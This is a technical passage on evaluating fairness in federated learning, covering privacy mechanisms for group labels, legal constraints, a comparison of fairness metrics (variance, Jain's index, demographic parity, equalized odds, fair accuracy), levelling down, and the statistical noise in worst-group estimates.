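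The challenge also showed the limits of per-hospital scores. The researchers could not trace the weak results to a cause because the test data included too little information about scanners and patients. Setting up the software took several weeks, and five institutions ran only some of the models, mainly because of problems with their graphics processors. Four institutions dropped out of the ranking as a result. If hospitals with old or unusual equipment drop out most often, the evaluation will tend to miss the places where a model is most likely to fail.

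### When people will not disclose their group

A hospital usually knows its patients' age and sex, but the owner of a phone may not want to reveal their race or religion to anyone, even as part of a secure total. Under local differential privacy, each phone randomizes its answer before sending it. For any two true answers, the probability of sending any given report differs by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$.

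The simplest method is randomized response. The phone reports the true group with probability $a = e^{\epsilon}/(1+e^{\epsilon})$ and the other group otherwise. At a budget of 1.1, it tells the truth three times out of four. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 phones belong to the minority. About 750 of them will say so, but so will 2,250 of the 9,000 others, which makes 3,000 reports, or 30%. No single report proves anything about its sender, yet the evaluator can recover the true share:

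$$p = \frac{0.30 - (1-a)}{2a-1} = \frac{0.30-0.25}{0.50} = 10\%$$

Measuring accuracy this way is harder because the randomized labels mix the groups. If the model's accuracy is 40% for the minority and 72% for the majority, the phones labeled as minority will average 64% and the rest 71%, so a 32-point gap looks like a 7-point gap. The evaluator could correct for the mixing, but if phones send their true accuracy along with the randomized label, the accuracy reveals the group, because a score of 40% suggests the minority whatever the label is.

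Juarez and Korolova (2022), in *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, therefore randomize both. In their first mechanism, each phone does the following:

1. It randomizes its group as above.
2. If this changed the group, it replaces its accuracy with zero.
3. It rounds its accuracy $v$ to $+1$ with probability $(1+v)/2$ and to $-1$ otherwise, so the result equals $v$ on average.
4. It applies randomized response to the sign and sends the group and the sign.

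A phone that ends up in the wrong group sends $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so it adds noise to that group's total but does not shift it on average. The server adds up the signs for each group and divides by $a(2b-1)n$, where $b$ is the probability of keeping the sign and $n$ is the group's true size. The second mechanism adds Laplace noise to the accuracy instead of rounding it.

Juarez and Korolova calculated the budget needed to keep the error in the gap below a given limit with 99% probability. Each cell gives the budget for the rounding mechanism and then for the Laplace mechanism. A dash means no budget is enough, because rounding alone adds too much noise.

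| Clients | Within 10 points | Within 1 point | Within 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 thousand | 1.86 / 2.56 | – / 17.89 | – / 178.89 |
| 1 million | 0.63 / 0.71 | – / 6.32 | – / 56.57 |
| 10 million | 0.23 / 0.21 | 1.86 / 2.56 | – / 17.89 |
| 100 million | 0.08 / 0.07 | 0.63 / 0.71 | – / 6.32 |
| 1 billion | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.23 / 0.21 | 1.86 / 2.56 |

With 10 million phones, a budget of 1.86 keeps the error within one point. The limits are conservative. In a simulation with 10 million clients and a budget of 1, the average error was about 0.08 points with either mechanism, less than a tenth of the limit.

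The stated privacy budgets are slightly off. One step in the privacy proof for the rounding mechanism requires $2e^{\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2}/(1+e^{\epsilon_2})$ to be no larger than $e^{\epsilon_1}$, which is false for any positive $\epsilon_2$. The stated budget of 1.86 is really about 2.4. The tuned Laplace mechanism gives phones in the wrong group a different amount of noise, so a very extreme value can reveal whether a phone changed its group. With equal noise the guarantee holds, and one-point precision for 10 million phones needs a budget of about 2.5, close to that of the rounding mechanism.

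A more serious limit is that the table assumes two groups of equal size. Juarez and Korolova find that the error grows rapidly for minorities below 1% of clients. Their formula gives these results for the rounding mechanism with 10 million phones and a stated budget of 1.86:

| Minority's share | Standard deviation of the measured gap | 99% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.1 points | 1 point |
| 1/16 | 0.3 points | 3.4 points |
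| 1% | 1.9 points | 19 points |
| 0.1% | 18 points | no useful limit |

At a share of 1%, about 87,000 minority members correctly report the minority group, but 1.3 million majority members report it too. The noise from these false reports hardly changes as the minority shrinks, so for very small groups, halving the size nearly doubles the error, whereas ordinary sampling error would grow by only about 40%.

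The evaluator also needs to know the group's true size. Overestimating it by 10% would reduce an accuracy of 72% to 65% and create a false gap. Juarez and Korolova consider even a 50% error harmless when the groups are balanced, but their comparison appears to cover only random noise, not this shift.

### Estimating group membership instead

LinkedIn measures differences by race in the United States although only about 6% of its members there have stated their race. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe the system, which estimates the probability that a member belongs to each of six groups from their surname and postal area. Each member then counts fractionally towards every group. If $P_i(g)$ is the probability that member $i$ belongs to group $g$, and $v_i$ is the model's result for that member, the group's score is

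$$\mu_g = \frac{\sum_i P_i(g)\,v_i}{\sum_i P_i(g)}$$

One team at the company holds the probabilities and another holds the model's results. They match their records through encrypted member numbers, and the first team adds up the second team's encrypted results, weighted by the probabilities. The first team then multiplies both sums in the formula by the same random number before returning them for decryption, so the second team can calculate their ratio but not the sums themselves. Where members have stated their race, the system applies randomized response with a privacy budget of 4.5, which changes 5.26% of the answers. That budget is weak protection by itself, and Osoba and colleagues rely on the encryption, deletion of the data after each run, and rules about who may run a test.

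Fractional counting can make a gap look smaller. Take two equally large groups with accuracies of 40% and 72%, and suppose the system is 80% sure of everyone's group and right 80% of the time. The formula gives 50% and 62%, so the gap shrinks from 32 points to less than 12. (This assumes that accuracy depends only on a person's group and not also on, say, where they live.)

Osoba and colleagues tested two ranking systems and found no significant difference between groups in either. This result would be more reassuring if the labels were known. For one of the tests, they also merged the six groups into two, Black, Hispanic and Native American members in one and everyone else in the other, because the test needed enough examples of every pairing of groups. Merging could easily hide a problem that affected only Native American members.

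### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits using certain sensitive data, including race, religion and health, unless one of its listed exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. Age and sex are not among these sensitive categories, but the regulation's general rules still cover them. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous totals, though it still covers the work of calculating them from people's records.

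The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

Federated evaluation suits these conditions well because the labels never leave the hospital. But the permission applies to the system's provider, and a hospital that only tests another organization's model may need a separate legal basis for using its patients' data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to organizations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk, so evaluators should check which wording is in force.

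Privacy law can also shrink the population an evaluator measures. Osoba and colleagues had to exclude members in some US states because of local laws. In one of their tests, every group's score was below 80% of the score on the system's full test data, probably because of such exclusions.

### Groups too small to report

Many organizations, including LinkedIn, publish nothing about groups below a minimum size. This protects people who would be easy to identify, but it also removes results for the groups that an average hides most easily. In the 30:2 network from the earlier experiment, each of the two minority nodes could subtract its own count from the group's total and learn the other's exactly. Requiring at least three nodes per group would prevent this, but it would also remove the minority's 39% from the report while leaving the majority's 72%.

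Withholding the minority group's accuracy is not enough to keep it private. A reader can calculate it from the overall accuracy, the majority group's accuracy and the group sizes, so the organization would also have to withhold one of those.

A network can resolve part of the conflict between protecting privacy and reporting on small groups by applying the minimum patient count to the total instead of to each participant. Suppose forty hospitals each have eight test patients from a group, and the minimum is ten. If every hospital suppresses its own count, the evaluator gets nothing. If the hospitals send their counts through secure aggregation and the server checks the total, it can publish a result for all 320 patients without any hospital revealing its count.

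This doesn't help a group that is small in the whole network. The evaluator can collect results over a longer period or merge the group with another that has similar data, though merging may hide a gap between the two. An independent auditor with access to the exact counts could check whether accuracy falls below an agreed minimum and publish only the answer. If none of these is possible, the published table should still list the group as unmeasured and give the reason.

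## Choosing which figures to report

An evaluator who has the correct and total counts for every group still has to choose which numbers to publish. Papers on federated learning summarize differences between clients or groups in at least eight ways, and some of these measures can give their best score to a model that is worse for everybody.

The 30:2 experiment with upside-down images is a useful test because the paper reports both groups' accuracy. Besides EL, DAC and FACADE, Biswas and colleagues ran DePRL, in which each node keeps its own final layers and shares only the rest of its model. The table gives the accuracy-based figures for all four methods.

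| Figure | Formula | EL | DAC | DePRL | FACADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy | $A_{\text{maj}}$ | 71.99% | 72.21% | 58.47% | 73.32% |
| Minority accuracy (worst group) | $\min_g A_g$ | 38.77% | 34.94% | 52.56% | 59.96% |
| Mean over nodes | $\bar{A} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k A_k$ | 69.91% | 69.88% | 58.10% | 72.48% |
| Mean over the $G$ groups | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_g A_g$ | 55.4% | 53.6% | 55.5% | 66.6% |
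| Gap in points | $\max_g A_g - \min_g A_g$ | 33.2 | 37.3 | 5.9 | 13.4 |
| Variance across nodes | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (A_k - \bar{A})^2$ | 64.7 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 10.5 |
| Worst 10% of nodes | mean $A_k$ of the three worst | 49.8% | 47.4% | 54.5% | 64.4% |
| Jain's index | $(\sum_k A_k)^2 / (K \sum_k A_k^2)$ | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The first three rows come from the paper. The others follow from them if every node's accuracy equals its group's. This assumption should be nearly exact for EL, whose nodes end with one merged model and share a test set within each group. DePRL's nodes keep different final layers, so its true variance is probably a little higher than the calculated value.

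### Group accuracies, their mean and the worst group

A list of each group's accuracy and size is the most informative option, because readers can calculate the averages and the gap from it. It becomes impractical when every client is its own group. Kasthuri Arachchige and colleagues had 3,550 clients in one experiment, so they plotted the distribution of client scores instead, as *CRAFT* also does. This plot shows how many clients have poor scores but not which ones, so it can't replace a table of known groups.

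The equal-weight mean over groups stops the majority from dominating, but a gain for one group can still offset a loss for another. EL and DePRL have almost the same group mean, 55.4% and 55.5%, although one scores 72% and 39% on the two groups and the other 58% and 53%. Zhu and colleagues report the equal-weight mean over clients, the standard deviation and the worst client's score for each method. On images of polyps, for example, one method had a mean Dice score of 75.9%, but its worst client scored 58.8%.

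Worst-group accuracy can't rise unless the worst-served group does better, so it is the hardest of these figures to improve by accident. However, it doesn't measure how the other groups do. Splitting a group can lower the figure but never raise it, because a group's accuracy is an average over its subgroups. Two papers' worst-group figures are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same groups. The figure can also be very noisy when each client is a group. In *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes* (2026), one method's worst-client accuracy had a standard deviation of more than 20 points across three seeds in four of the test settings.

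The gap has at least two definitions. *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes* subtracts the worst client's accuracy from the best client's, while Naseer and Shoaib subtract it from the mean over clients. For the three clients in the opening example, with accuracies of 90%, 50% and 40%, the first definition gives 50 points and the second gives 20. Subtracting from the weighted mean of 85.5% instead would give 45.5 points. A paper that reports a gap therefore has to state how it was calculated. Under any of these definitions, the gap is zero whether a model has 60% accuracy for everyone or 90% for everyone.

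### Variance and the worst 10%

Many papers measure fairness by how much accuracy varies across clients. The practice goes back to *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019), which introduced q-FFL, a training method that gives more weight to clients with high loss. The idea came from wireless networks, where engineers study how evenly users share a scarce resource such as bandwidth. The paper calls one model fairer than another if its accuracy is more uniform across devices, and it measures uniformity mainly by variance. It also reports the average accuracy of the worst 10% and the best 10% of devices.

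Variance alone doesn't show whether the weak devices improved or the strong ones got worse, so it helps to report accuracy for the worst and best tenths of devices as well. On a dataset of vehicle sensor recordings, q-FFL cut the variance in accuracy across devices from 291 to 48. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 69.9% for the worst tenth of devices and fell only from 95.7% to 94.0% for the best tenth.

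Both figures remain common. Kasthuri Arachchige and colleagues measure fairness by the variance of clients' F1 scores, and *FAIRVAR* (Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt, 2025) uses the variance of accuracy. *CRAFT* reports the mean, the best 10% and the worst 10%. Much of the newest work still reports such figures, including *FedPCD* (October 2026), which gives the spread across clients and the worst 10%.

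The variance hides a small minority in much the same way as the average does. With two groups and no differences within them,

$$\text{Var} = p\,(1-p)\,(A_{\text{maj}} - A_{\text{min}})^2$$

where $p$ is the minority's share of the clients. Between the 24:8 and 30:2 splits, EL's gap more than doubled, from 14.4 to 33.2 points, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) rose only from 6.2 to 8.0 points. If the minority were 1% of a large network and the gap stayed at 33.2 points, the standard deviation would be just 3.3.

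The variance also doesn't show whether the few nodes that differ from the rest have lower or higher accuracy. If thirty nodes had 38.77% accuracy and two had 71.99%, the variance would be the same as EL's, although the model would perform poorly for almost everyone.

Papers also report variance in different units. Li and colleagues use squared percentage points, whereas Kasthuri Arachchige and colleagues use scores between 0 and 1, so their variance of 0.0103 on MNIST would be 103 in Li and colleagues' units. Because variance is squared, it also makes improvements look larger than the standard deviation does. The variance of 0.0103 is 24.4% below FedAvg's, but the standard deviation fell by only 13%, from 0.117 to 0.101. The average printed beside a variance may also use different weights. In their main table, Li and colleagues take the average over data points but compute the variance over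 devices.

The accuracy of the worst 10% is easier to interpret, and it needs no group labels, which makes it practical for a network of phones. But the cut-off doesn't depend on the size of the minority. A tenth of 32 nodes is 3.2, so in the 30:2 network the worst tenth contains both minority nodes and at least one majority node. For EL, rounding down to three nodes gives 49.8%, which is 11 points above the minority's real accuracy, and rounding up to four gives 55.4%. For a minority of 1% with the same accuracies, the worst tenth would average 68.7%, almost hiding the gap. If the minority is larger than a tenth, the figure covers only its worst-served members.

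### Jain's index

Jain's index comes from computer networking. It is 1 when every client has the same accuracy and $1/K$ when one of the $K$ clients has all the accuracy and the others have none. (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, give the minimum as 0, but an earlier survey, *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* (2021), has the correct value.) As *Benchmarking Mutual Information-based Loss Functions in Federated Learning* (2025) notes, the index depends only on the ratio of the standard deviation $\sigma$ to the mean:

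$$J = \frac{1}{1 + (\sigma/\bar{A})^2}$$

*Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* prefers the index to other measures because it has a fixed best value, so it shows how close a model is to perfect equality as well as which of two models is more equal. *FedPCD* uses it alongside the standard deviation because multiplying every client's accuracy by the same number leaves the index unchanged, so it doesn't grow just because accuracies are higher.

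In practice, almost all values of the index lie close to 1. EL's 33-point gap gives 0.987, and FACADE's 13-point gap gives 0.998. Even a model with zero accuracy for the minority and equal accuracy for everyone else would score $1-p$, which is 0.94 in the 30:2 network and 0.99 for a minority of 1%. *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) reports values between 0.92 and 1 for nearly every method on every dataset. On skin images, FedAvg scores 0.945 and the proposed method 0.958. Readers can convert these scores to a relative spread with $\sigma/\bar{A} = \sqrt{1/J - 1}$, which gives a standard deviation of 24% of the mean for FedAvg and 21% for the proposed method.

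The index also depends on which quantity it is computed from. Some papers use accuracies, while both surveys write the formula with each client's loss. Using EL's error rates instead of its accuracies would lower the index from 0.987 to 0.933.

*Convergence-Privacy-Fairness Trade-Off in Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) reports the variance rather than Jain's index because the variance is more sensitive to outliers. That sensitivity is useful when the minority consists of two nodes. EL's variance is six times FACADE's, while their Jain's indices differ by only about 0.01.

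### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Two more measures come from research on decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Demographic parity compares how often the model gives each answer to each group, whatever the right answer is. Equalized odds, which Chang and Shokri used on census data, makes the comparison only among cases with the same true label. For a task with many labels, Biswas and colleagues define a score for each by adding up the differences between the groups, $S=0$ and $S=1$:

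$$\text{DP} = \sum_{y} \left| P(\hat{Y}=y \mid S=0) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid S=1) \right|$$

$$\text{EO} = \sum_{y} \left| P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y, S=0) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y, S=1) \right|$$

Here $Y$ is the true label and $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer. Zero is the best score for both demographic parity and equalized odds. In the 30:2 network, EL scores 0.03 on demographic parity but 0.37 on equalized odds.

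The first score is so low because mistakes can cancel out in the totals. Suppose each group has 1,000 test images, 100 for each of ten labels, and the model's errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels. In the group with 72% accuracy, the model correctly labels 72 of the 100 cats. It also mislabels 252 of the other 900 images, a ninth of them (28) as cats, so it answers "cat" 100 times. In the group with 39% accuracy, it correctly labels 39 cats and mislabels 61 other images as cats, which again makes 100. The model gives each label 10% of the time in both groups, so demographic parity is perfect despite a 33-point accuracy gap. The score rises above zero only if the model chooses some wrong labels more often than others, for instance if it tends to mistake upside-down animals for frogs.

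With the 14:2 split of the Flickr-Mammals photographs, demographic parity ranks the methods misleadingly. EL has the best (lowest) score, 0.0057, despite a 15-point accuracy gap, while DePRL has almost no gap and the worst score, 0.0072.

Demographic parity can also make a perfect model look unfair. If 30% of one hospital's patients have a disease and 10% of another's do, a perfect model will give positive diagnoses at those different rates, which violates demographic parity. The measure makes sense when a positive answer is a benefit that the groups should receive equally often, but it is a poor measure of whether a diagnosis is right.

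Equalized odds comes much closer to the accuracy gap. When all labels are equally common, a group's accuracy is the mean of its accuracies on the separate labels. The average size of the per-label differences then can't be smaller than the accuracy gap, and it is larger if the minority does better on some labels and worse on others. The measure's main advantage is that it reveals differences that cancel out in overall accuracy. For example, a model could be equally accurate for two groups of patients but miss most of the cancers in one group and raise most of the false alarms in the other. Its drawback is that the evaluator needs separate counts for every label in every group, and some of those counts will be very small.

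The published scores do not quite match the formula. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common labels, so with a 33.2-point gap the sum over labels must be at least 3.3. The reported 0.37 fits a mean over the ten labels, which must be at least 0.33. If the researchers averaged demographic parity in the same way, it could not exceed 0.2, because the sum cannot exceed 2. EL's 0.03 would then be about 15% of the maximum, which is small but less negligible than it looks next to 0.37.

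*When the Server Steps In* (2026) takes the largest difference instead of a sum or a mean, as do Ali and colleagues. Scores called "equalized odds" are therefore comparable only if the papers combined the labels and groups in the same way.

### Levelling down

Judged by these two measures, the fairest method on CIFAR-10 is DePRL.

| Data and split | Method | Majority | Minority | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
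|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 30:2 | EL | 71.99% | 38.77% | 0.031 | 0.369 |
| | DePRL | 58.47% | 52.56% | 0.005 | 0.068 |
| | FACADE | 73.32% | 59.96% | 0.009 | 0.149 |
| Imagenette, 20:4 | EL | 70.17% | 56.06% | 0.019 | 0.157 |
| | DePRL | 43.67% | 42.64% | 0.009 | 0.039 |
| | FACADE | 69.61% | 64.15% | 0.006 | 0.063 |

Compared with EL on CIFAR-10, DePRL shrinks the gap by 27.3 points. The minority's gain accounts for 13.8 of these and the majority's loss for the other 13.5. One could defend this trade because the worst-off nodes benefit. Ranking DePRL above FACADE is harder to defend. DePRL is 15 points less accurate for the majority and seven points less accurate for the minority, yet it scores better on both measures, as well as on gap, variance and Jain's index.

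On Imagenette, DePRL narrows the gap between groups by doing much worse on both. Compared with EL, the majority loses 26.5 points and the minority loses 13.4, which almost closes the gap. DePRL has the best equalized odds score of the four methods on this dataset, even though no node would be better off with its model than with EL's.

Biswas and colleagues warn that DePRL's even results can be mistaken for fairness. They attribute its low accuracy to the private final layers, which overfit each node's own images. They add that a model guessing at random among ten labels would score perfectly on both measures, with 10% accuracy for everyone.

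Levelling down is not peculiar to DePRL. Malekmohammadi and Yu (2024), in *Semi-Variance Reduction for Fair Federated Learning*, argue that methods designed to be fair often hold back the clients that were doing well, because they concentrate on the losses of the worst-off. *FedPCD* includes an extreme case. AFL, a method that trains for the worst-served client, had the smallest spread across clients in all six CIFAR-100 settings, but its accuracy was between 5.64% and 14.55%, while the best methods reached between 18.33% and 36.47%. (The small spread is not a reliable feature of AFL. In Kharaghani and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-100, it had the largest variance of eight methods.)

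Some definitions of fairness are meant to rule this out. Li and colleagues aim for more uniform accuracy at the same or a similar average, and Kasthuri Arachchige and colleagues look for a model that lowers both the variance and the average loss. Kharaghani and colleagues compare variances only among models whose average loss is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. With a modest tolerance, DePRL would probably not qualify, since its overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 14 points below FACADE's. Levelling down within the tolerance still counts as fairer, however, because a model that lowers the majority's accuracy by one point without helping the minority has a lower variance.

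### A score that combines accuracy and the gap

Biswas and colleagues propose their own remedy, which they call fair accuracy. For $k$ groups with accuracies $\text{Acc}_j$ between 0 and 1, it is

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{fair}} = \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}\text{Acc}_j + (1-\lambda)\left(1 - \left(\max_j \text{Acc}_j - \min_j \text{Acc}_j\right)\right)$$

The first part is the mean over groups and the second is one minus the gap. They set $\lambda$ to 2/3 so that the score would slightly favor accurate models while still penalizing large gaps.

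With two groups, this choice has a consequence that the paper doesn't mention. Write $M$ for the better group's accuracy and $m$ for the worse group's. Then

$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{M+m}{2} + \frac{1}{3}\,(1 - M + m) = \frac{M + m + 1 - M + m}{3} = \frac{1+2m}{3}$$

The better group's accuracy cancels out, so the formula gives (1 + 2 × 0.3877)/3, or 59.18%, for EL at the 30:2 split and 73.31% for FACADE. These values match the published table exactly, as do those for DAC and DePRL.

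So with two groups, fair accuracy is worst-group accuracy rescaled to run from 33.3% to 100%. It ranks the methods in the same order but shrinks the differences by a third, so FACADE's 21.2-point lead over EL for the minority becomes 14.1 points. A model with accuracies of 100% and 60% gets the same score as one with 60% for both groups, so the score doesn't penalize lowering the majority's accuracy. It ranks FACADE above DePRL only because the minority's accuracy is higher under FACADE.

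For other values of $\lambda$, a one-point gain for the better of two groups changes the score by $3\lambda/2 - 1$ points, so the score falls when $\lambda$ is below 2/3.

With more than two groups, $\lambda = 2/3$ is too low. For $k$ groups, the best group's accuracy has a weight of $\lambda/k - (1-\lambda)$, which is positive only if $\lambda$ is above $k/(k+1)$. With three groups and $\lambda = 2/3$, the weight is −1/9. The three-group network that Trinca trained with EL, with accuracies of 66.13%, 58.50% and 39.54%, would score 61.0%. If the best group fell to the level of the middle one and nothing else changed, the score would rise to 61.8%, so the metric would reward the levelling down it was designed to expose. Biswas and colleagues also used 2/3 for their four colour groups, so each point gained by the best group lowers their score by a sixth of a point.

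The paper also states that fair accuracy reaches its maximum of 1 when the groups' accuracies are equal, but equality alone isn't enough. If every group has accuracy $a$, the score is $\lambda a + (1-\lambda)$, which for any positive $\lambda$ equals 1 only when $a = 1$. With $\lambda = 2/3$, random guessing among ten labels would score 40%.

The paper's text gives EL's fair accuracy as 60.8%, the highest value observed during training, while its table gives 59.18%. Solving the formula for $m$ gives a minority accuracy of about 41% at that peak, two points higher than at the end of training. Picking each method's best round favors methods whose results fluctuate, so a report should identify the round its figures come from.

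The weight a combined score gives to fairness can depend on how many times the researchers repeated the experiment. Kharaghani and colleagues choose a training round and settings by maximizing the average validation accuracy minus $1.96\sqrt{v/s}$, where $v$ is the variance across clients and $s$ is the number of training runs with different random seeds. If clients' accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the penalty is 11.3 points with three runs but 5.7 with twelve.

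### A minimum report

A short table can show both how well a model performs for its worst-off group and how much that reduces performance for everyone else, which no single number can do. This table uses the CIFAR-10 results at 30:2.

| | EL | DePRL | FACADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright images: 30 nodes, about 46,900 training images | 71.99% ± 0.70 | 58.47% ± 0.59 | 73.32% ± 0.15 |
| Upside-down images: 2 nodes, about 3,100 training images | 38.77% ± 0.62 | 52.56% ± 0.78 | 59.96% ± 0.72 |
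| Worst group | Upside-down, 38.77% | Upside-down, 52.56% | Upside-down, 59.96% |
| Average, each node counted once | 69.91% ± 0.67 | 58.10% ± 0.57 | 72.48% ± 0.19 |
| Spread (±) | Probably the standard deviation over four runs | Same | Same |

The table shows that FACADE is better than DePRL for both groups, although DePRL has the smaller gap. It also shows that switching from EL to DePRL would lower accuracy by 13.5 points for each of thirty nodes and raise it by 13.8 points for each of the other two. No formula can decide whether that is acceptable, because it depends on what the model is for.

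Biswas and colleagues don't define their ± values, which are probably standard deviations over the four runs that Trinca's thesis describes. A real report should define its measure of spread, give the number of test items in each group, list any group the evaluator could not measure, and identify the training round. If the labels have different consequences, as "tumour" and "no tumour" do, each group needs a separate row for each label. In a network of thousands of phones, the rows could be types of device, with an extra row for the accuracy of the worst 10% of phones to reveal problems that no known group explains.

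The worst-group row also needs a rule for combining seeds. Suppose two groups score 60% and 70% in one run, and 70% and 60% in the next. Averaging each group first gives 65% for both, so worst-group accuracy appears to be 65%. Taking the minimum in each run first gives 60%, which is the accuracy of the worse-served group in both runs. If the same group is always worst, as in the table, the two methods agree. Otherwise the report should give the average of the minimums and state that it does.

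## Judging a measured gap: noise, difficulty and unfairness

A low score for the minority can come from bad luck in a small test set, from data that are harder to classify, or from training that neglected the group. An evaluator has to work out which cause applies before choosing a remedy. Checking for luck first is sensible because it requires no new training.

### How precise one group's accuracy is

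If a group has $n$ test items and the model gets a share $a$ of them right, the standard error of that accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For 200 minority items at 80% accuracy, the standard error is 2.8 points, so a 95% interval extends about 5.5 points (1.96 standard errors) in each direction. More majority data would hardly narrow the interval for the gap between the groups. With 3,000 majority items, that interval is still ±5.7 points, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from the minority sample.

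Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many items. At 80% accuracy, an interval of ±2 points needs about 1,540 items, and an interval of ±1 point needs about 6,150.

The formula assumes the items are independent, but a model tends to get several images of the same patient right or wrong together. If each patient supplies $m$ images whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the squared standard error grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 200 images from 20 patients and a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error grows from ±5.5 to ±9.3 points.

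A report should give a confidence interval for every group's score. A common method is the bootstrap, which redraws the test items at random, with replacement, thousands of times and records how much the score varies. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), on hate-speech classifiers, recommends using bootstrap intervals and interpreting results for sparse groups cautiously. The bootstrap can fail for such groups. If a model gets 12 out of 12 items right, every redrawn sample also scores 100%, so the interval has no width. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a more sensible range of 76% to 100%.

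### Why the worst client looks worse than it is

Suppose 100 clients have 50 test items each, and the model's true accuracy is 80% for every one of them. Each client's measured accuracy has a standard error of 5.7 points. The lowest of the 100 scores will typically be about 66%, and the worst tenth will average about 70%, even though the model serves every client equally well.

| Test items per client | Typical lowest score | Average of the worst tenth | Average gap between best and worst |
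|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66% | 70% | 28 points |
| 200 | 73% | 75% | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 77% | 78% | 6 points |

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that this exaggeration affects every summary of group differences it examines, including the gap between the best and worst groups, the largest distance from the mean, and the variance. For example, if a model is compared across 40 languages and 15 age groups, language could look like the bigger problem only because each language has fewer test items.

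For the variance, they can calculate the excess exactly. It equals the average squared standard error of the groups, so an evaluator can subtract it:

$$\text{corrected variance} = \text{observed variance} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\text{SE}_k^2$$

In the example with 50 items per client, the observed variance averages 32 squared points and the correction is also about 32, so the corrected variance is roughly zero.

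A bootstrap interval for the variance needs a second correction. Each bootstrap sample contains the noise of the original test set plus new noise from resampling, so its variance is about 64, and subtracting 32 still leaves 32. Lum and colleagues simulated this case of 100 equally well-served groups a thousand times. The 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero with one correction or none, but 99.7% of them did with both.

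They also tested a model that predicts income from US census data. Under the plain bootstrap intervals, its true positive rate, the share of high earners it identified, appeared to differ by race and by age. The corrected intervals for both differences included zero. One racial group made up only 0.9% of the test data, and the oldest age group 0.1%.

To measure the worst client's accuracy, an evaluator can identify that client on one half of the test data and score it on the other half. In the example, the client that looks worst on its first 25 items will average 80% on the other 25. This method slightly overestimates the worst client's accuracy, because the chosen client may not be the true worst one. It also leaves fewer items for the final score.

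The alternative is to use all the data and widen the intervals. Ordinary 95% intervals would flag about five of the hundred equal clients by chance. A simple correction gives 95% confidence in all hundred intervals at once by extending each one 3.5 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. That is about 20 points either way, so a score of 66% would no longer stand out. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses the bootstrap to calculate bounds that hold for every group simultaneously, at least in large samples, so an auditor can look at all the results before picking out the worst group. Rescaling the bounds makes them useful for a much wider range of group sizes but loosens them for the largest groups.

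### Which clients report, and which training run

In a network of phones, only some clients can report in each round. *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (Kuo, Thaker and colleagues, 2022) measured how this affects the choice between versions of a model trained with different settings, such as the step size. The researchers repeatedly drew 16 versions, picked the one with the lowest error on a sample of clients, and then checked its error on all clients. Small samples raised the typical error of the chosen version by up to 8% on CIFAR-10 and up to 2% on three other datasets. On CIFAR-10 and on Reddit posts, many versions performed poorly overall but extremely well for a few clients, so a small sample could easily select one of them.

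About 100 clients were enough to come close to a full evaluation, although CIFAR-10 had only 100 evaluation clients in total, so sampling saved nothing there. Kuo and colleagues judged the samples by average error, but measuring a minority group's error takes a larger sample. A random sample of 100 clients will include about six from a group that makes up 1/16 of the network, and it has a 37% chance of including none from a group that makes up 1%. The evaluator should therefore sample each known group separately. Any noise added for privacy increases the uncertainty further.

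Randomness in training also affects the measured gap. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained the same small network 50 times on census data to predict income. Overall performance hardly changed from run to run, but the difference in error rates between women and men varied widely. They attribute this to predictions for under-represented groups, which change most easily during training.

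They then separated two sources of randomness. The differences between runs mostly disappeared when they varied only the network's starting parameters, but were as large as before when they varied only the order of the training examples. The most recent training steps had the strongest influence, and a deliberately chosen order could widen or narrow the gap within a single pass through the data.

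This was centralized training, but federated training seems likely to have the same weakness, because the clients in the last few rounds supply the most recent updates. The worst client's accuracy in Naseer and Shoaib's experiment kept fluctuating late in training, which fits this pattern. A developer could make a model look fairer by stopping training at a round when the gap happens to be small.

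The usual remedy is to repeat the training with several random seeds. When that takes too much compute, Ganesh and colleagues propose measuring how much the gap changes between passes late in a single run, which they found to be a good substitute. Neither method makes up for a small test set. If five models are all tested on the same 200 minority items, averaging their scores leaves most of the uncertainty from the small sample.

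Noise can't explain the 33-point gap in the 30:2 experiment. The minority's accuracy varied by only 0.62 points between runs. If its test set was the usual 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the standard error was about 0.5 points.

### Borrowing information from other groups

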